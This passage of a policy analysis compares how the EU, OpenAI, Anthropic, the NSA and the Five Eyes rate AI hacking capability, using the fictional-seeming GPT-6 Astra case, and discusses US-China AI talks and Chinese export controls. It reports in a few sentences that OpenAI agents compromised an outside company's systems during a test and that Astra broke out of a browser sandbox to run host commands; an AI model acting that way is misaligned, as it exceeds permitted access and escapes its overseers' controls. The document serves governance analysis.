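Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations, which puts it above the threshold for the presumption. Training one with 30 billion parameters on the same data takes about 2.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If its developer then trained the smaller model intensively on hacking, it could become the more dangerous of the two and still fall below the threshold. The number of calculations is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of a model's skill at breaking into networks.

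Providers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that lists hacking as one of four risks to assess. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The published Five Eyes texts contain no comparable penalty.

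The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A hacking system built only for a French intelligence agency would be exempt, for example, but it would lose the exemption if the developer also sold it to banks. The EU can therefore examine the ordinary version of an American model but has no authority over a version used only by intelligence agencies.

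European rules could still conflict with American secrecy. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can disable a type of power station controller and classifies the result. The developer has to give the Commission its own risk assessment, but it would break American law by handing over the NSA's. The Commission might accept safeguards that the NSA knows are inadequate. A Five Eyes agreement would not fix this, because the Commission would not be part of it. The governments would need a way to at least warn the Commission without sharing the details.

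### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating obliges it to do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.
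- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

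GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get this rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives 7 August as the date of the first finding that the model might be Critical. By then OpenAI had another reason to worry, because some of its agents had compromised an outside company's systems during a hacking test, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run for longer and moved risky work onto better isolated computers.

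According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had broken out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also found two unknown flaws in software that testers had expected it to attack through known ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the new safeguards might also block legitimate work.

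The pause delayed OpenAI and cost it money, which is evidence that the policy had some effect. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged the evidence and chose the date, and outsiders cannot tell whether the duty to halt began on 7 August, when Astra might have been Critical, or on 1 September, when OpenAI said it was.

OpenAI then released Astra to the public with safeguards, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* confirms, and at first limited its most advanced hacking functions to selected testers. The model itself refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has additional filters and account checks that should catch many of them. Even so, a government might want a say in whether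 these protections are good enough.

OpenAI can also change its promises. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By late August 2026, Zhipu had published GLM-5.3, whose safeguards are easy to bypass. OpenAI has not said that it relied on the clause, but its rivals' behaviour could now weaken a rule that is supposed to be based on how dangerous Astra itself is.

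In November OpenAI let four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. More people can now see the evidence, though OpenAI still decides whom to invite.

### Anthropic has no matching hacking threshold

Anthropic's closest equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls "a voluntary framework". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive hacking is not among the policy's four threat models and has no formal rating, although it influenced more of the company's decisions that summer than anything else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, but lists none for hacking.

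Anthropic limits access to models because of hacking risks even when the policy does not require it to, as it did in April when it kept Mythos Preview from general sale. This lets Anthropic act before a model crosses a set threshold, but outsiders have no published threshold to hold the company to.

The law fills some of this gap. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's law on frontier AI, which does cover hacking. OpenAI has a similar document for California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's voluntary and legal policies may define catastrophic risk differently. The voluntary policy covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal policy starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance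 Framework for enterprises*. NotPetya, the Russian malware that cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion in 2017, would fall far below the voluntary policy's damage threshold but well above the legal one.

Even where Anthropic has thresholds, it does not always publish what would cross them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's decisions on marginal cases "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. He wanted to know what higher score would have triggered the next biological threshold. A written cut-off would answer his question, but it might bind the company to a number that a new kind of test had made meaningless.

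### One model, five answers

GPT-6 Astra shows how far apart these systems are.

| Whose label | What it depends on | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Zero-days or new attacks against well-defended systems | Critical |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, if Anthropic had made the model | Other risks, but not hacking | No hacking rating |
| The NSA | A secret test and threshold | Unknown |
| The EU | Size of the training run, or a Commission decision | Very probably "systemic risk" |
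| The Five Eyes | Nothing published | No label |

Britain's institute doesn't assign labels either, but it concluded in December that its own test supported OpenAI's rating. That makes Astra an easy case, and disagreement is more likely over a slightly weaker model.

Suppose a developer's next model finds zero-days in ordinary business software but usually fails against the best-defended systems. OpenAI would rate it High and could sell it with safeguards. The NSA might place the model above its threshold because American hospitals run ordinary business software, or below it because people can already download a model that does nearly as well. Under its framework, OpenAI judges whether a risk is new by comparing the model with the tools of about 2021, while an agency deciding what to hold back now has more reason to compare it with today's free alternatives.

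The labels also lead to different actions. OpenAI's label determines how engineers protect the model while they build it. The NSA's allows up to 30 days of government access, and the EU's requires tests and incident reports. The five governments would gain more by agreeing on which test results they will accept from one another, and what each result should trigger, than by merging the labels into one rating. An Australian official could then use an OpenAI finding without adopting OpenAI's view of acceptable risk.

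### The talks with China

The governments most worried about Chinese hackers also have reasons to talk to Beijing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails".

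Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included this. In 2024, the two countries had made a narrower promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

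An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake, such as blaming China for a criminal gang's attack. Suppose an AI agent running on a server in Shenzhen shuts down a port in Sydney. If the agent runs on ARTEX, investigators may be unable to tell who sent it. An American official could use the channel to ask Beijing to shut down the server and say whether it belonged to the state. China might lie, but it would have a reason to help if a criminal gang was responsible.

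Australia has no announced place in that channel. It would have to rely on the United States to put its questions to China and relay the answers, and the United States might have promised China not to share some of what it heard. The five governments should agree in advance on what the United States may tell China about an attack on a partner and how quickly it will pass on the reply.

### China's draft export controls

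On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and large groups of computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover installing a restricted model abroad, but not using one through a website, an app or a connection to its developer's computers. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until China adopts a final list, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

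China would thus not restrict the kind of remote use that Washington restricted in June. Both governments are lenient with models that anyone can download, since the American review excludes them and China offers them an easier licence.

The draft would make little difference to the Chinese models an Australian bank can already download. It could matter if the bank wanted a Chinese company to install a closed model in Sydney, because the Chinese government could refuse permission.

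### Can the alliance restrict China and talk to it?

Those who think the two policies support each other say restrictions give China a reason to negotiate and protect the five countries if the talks fail. Their best precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 through a committee called CoCom. They kept the limits even after Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent clashes between their navies.

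The opposing argument is that Beijing will not discuss its AI accidents with a group of countries trying to hold back its industry. China has broken off talks over other disputes. It suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. If China also closed a channel for discussing AI accidents whenever relations were bad, the channel would be unavailable when both sides most needed it.

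Talks could also undercut the restrictions. Trump might relax chip controls in return for something unrelated to AI, and the other four governments could find out afterwards. In that case, they would have asked their companies to give up Chinese business for a policy the US had already traded away.

The two policies have coexisted so far, though only for a few weeks. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect in November, the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, and neither side is known to have cancelled the dialogue. The precedents suggest that talks are easier to combine with controls on specific dangerous technology than with an open attempt to keep a rival behind permanently. American officials have described their aims in both ways.

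The United States' allies can also hold talks of their own. Britain signed its own naval agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and Canada did so in 1989. Either country could ask China for a direct line for AI incidents, provided it told its partners what it planned to say.
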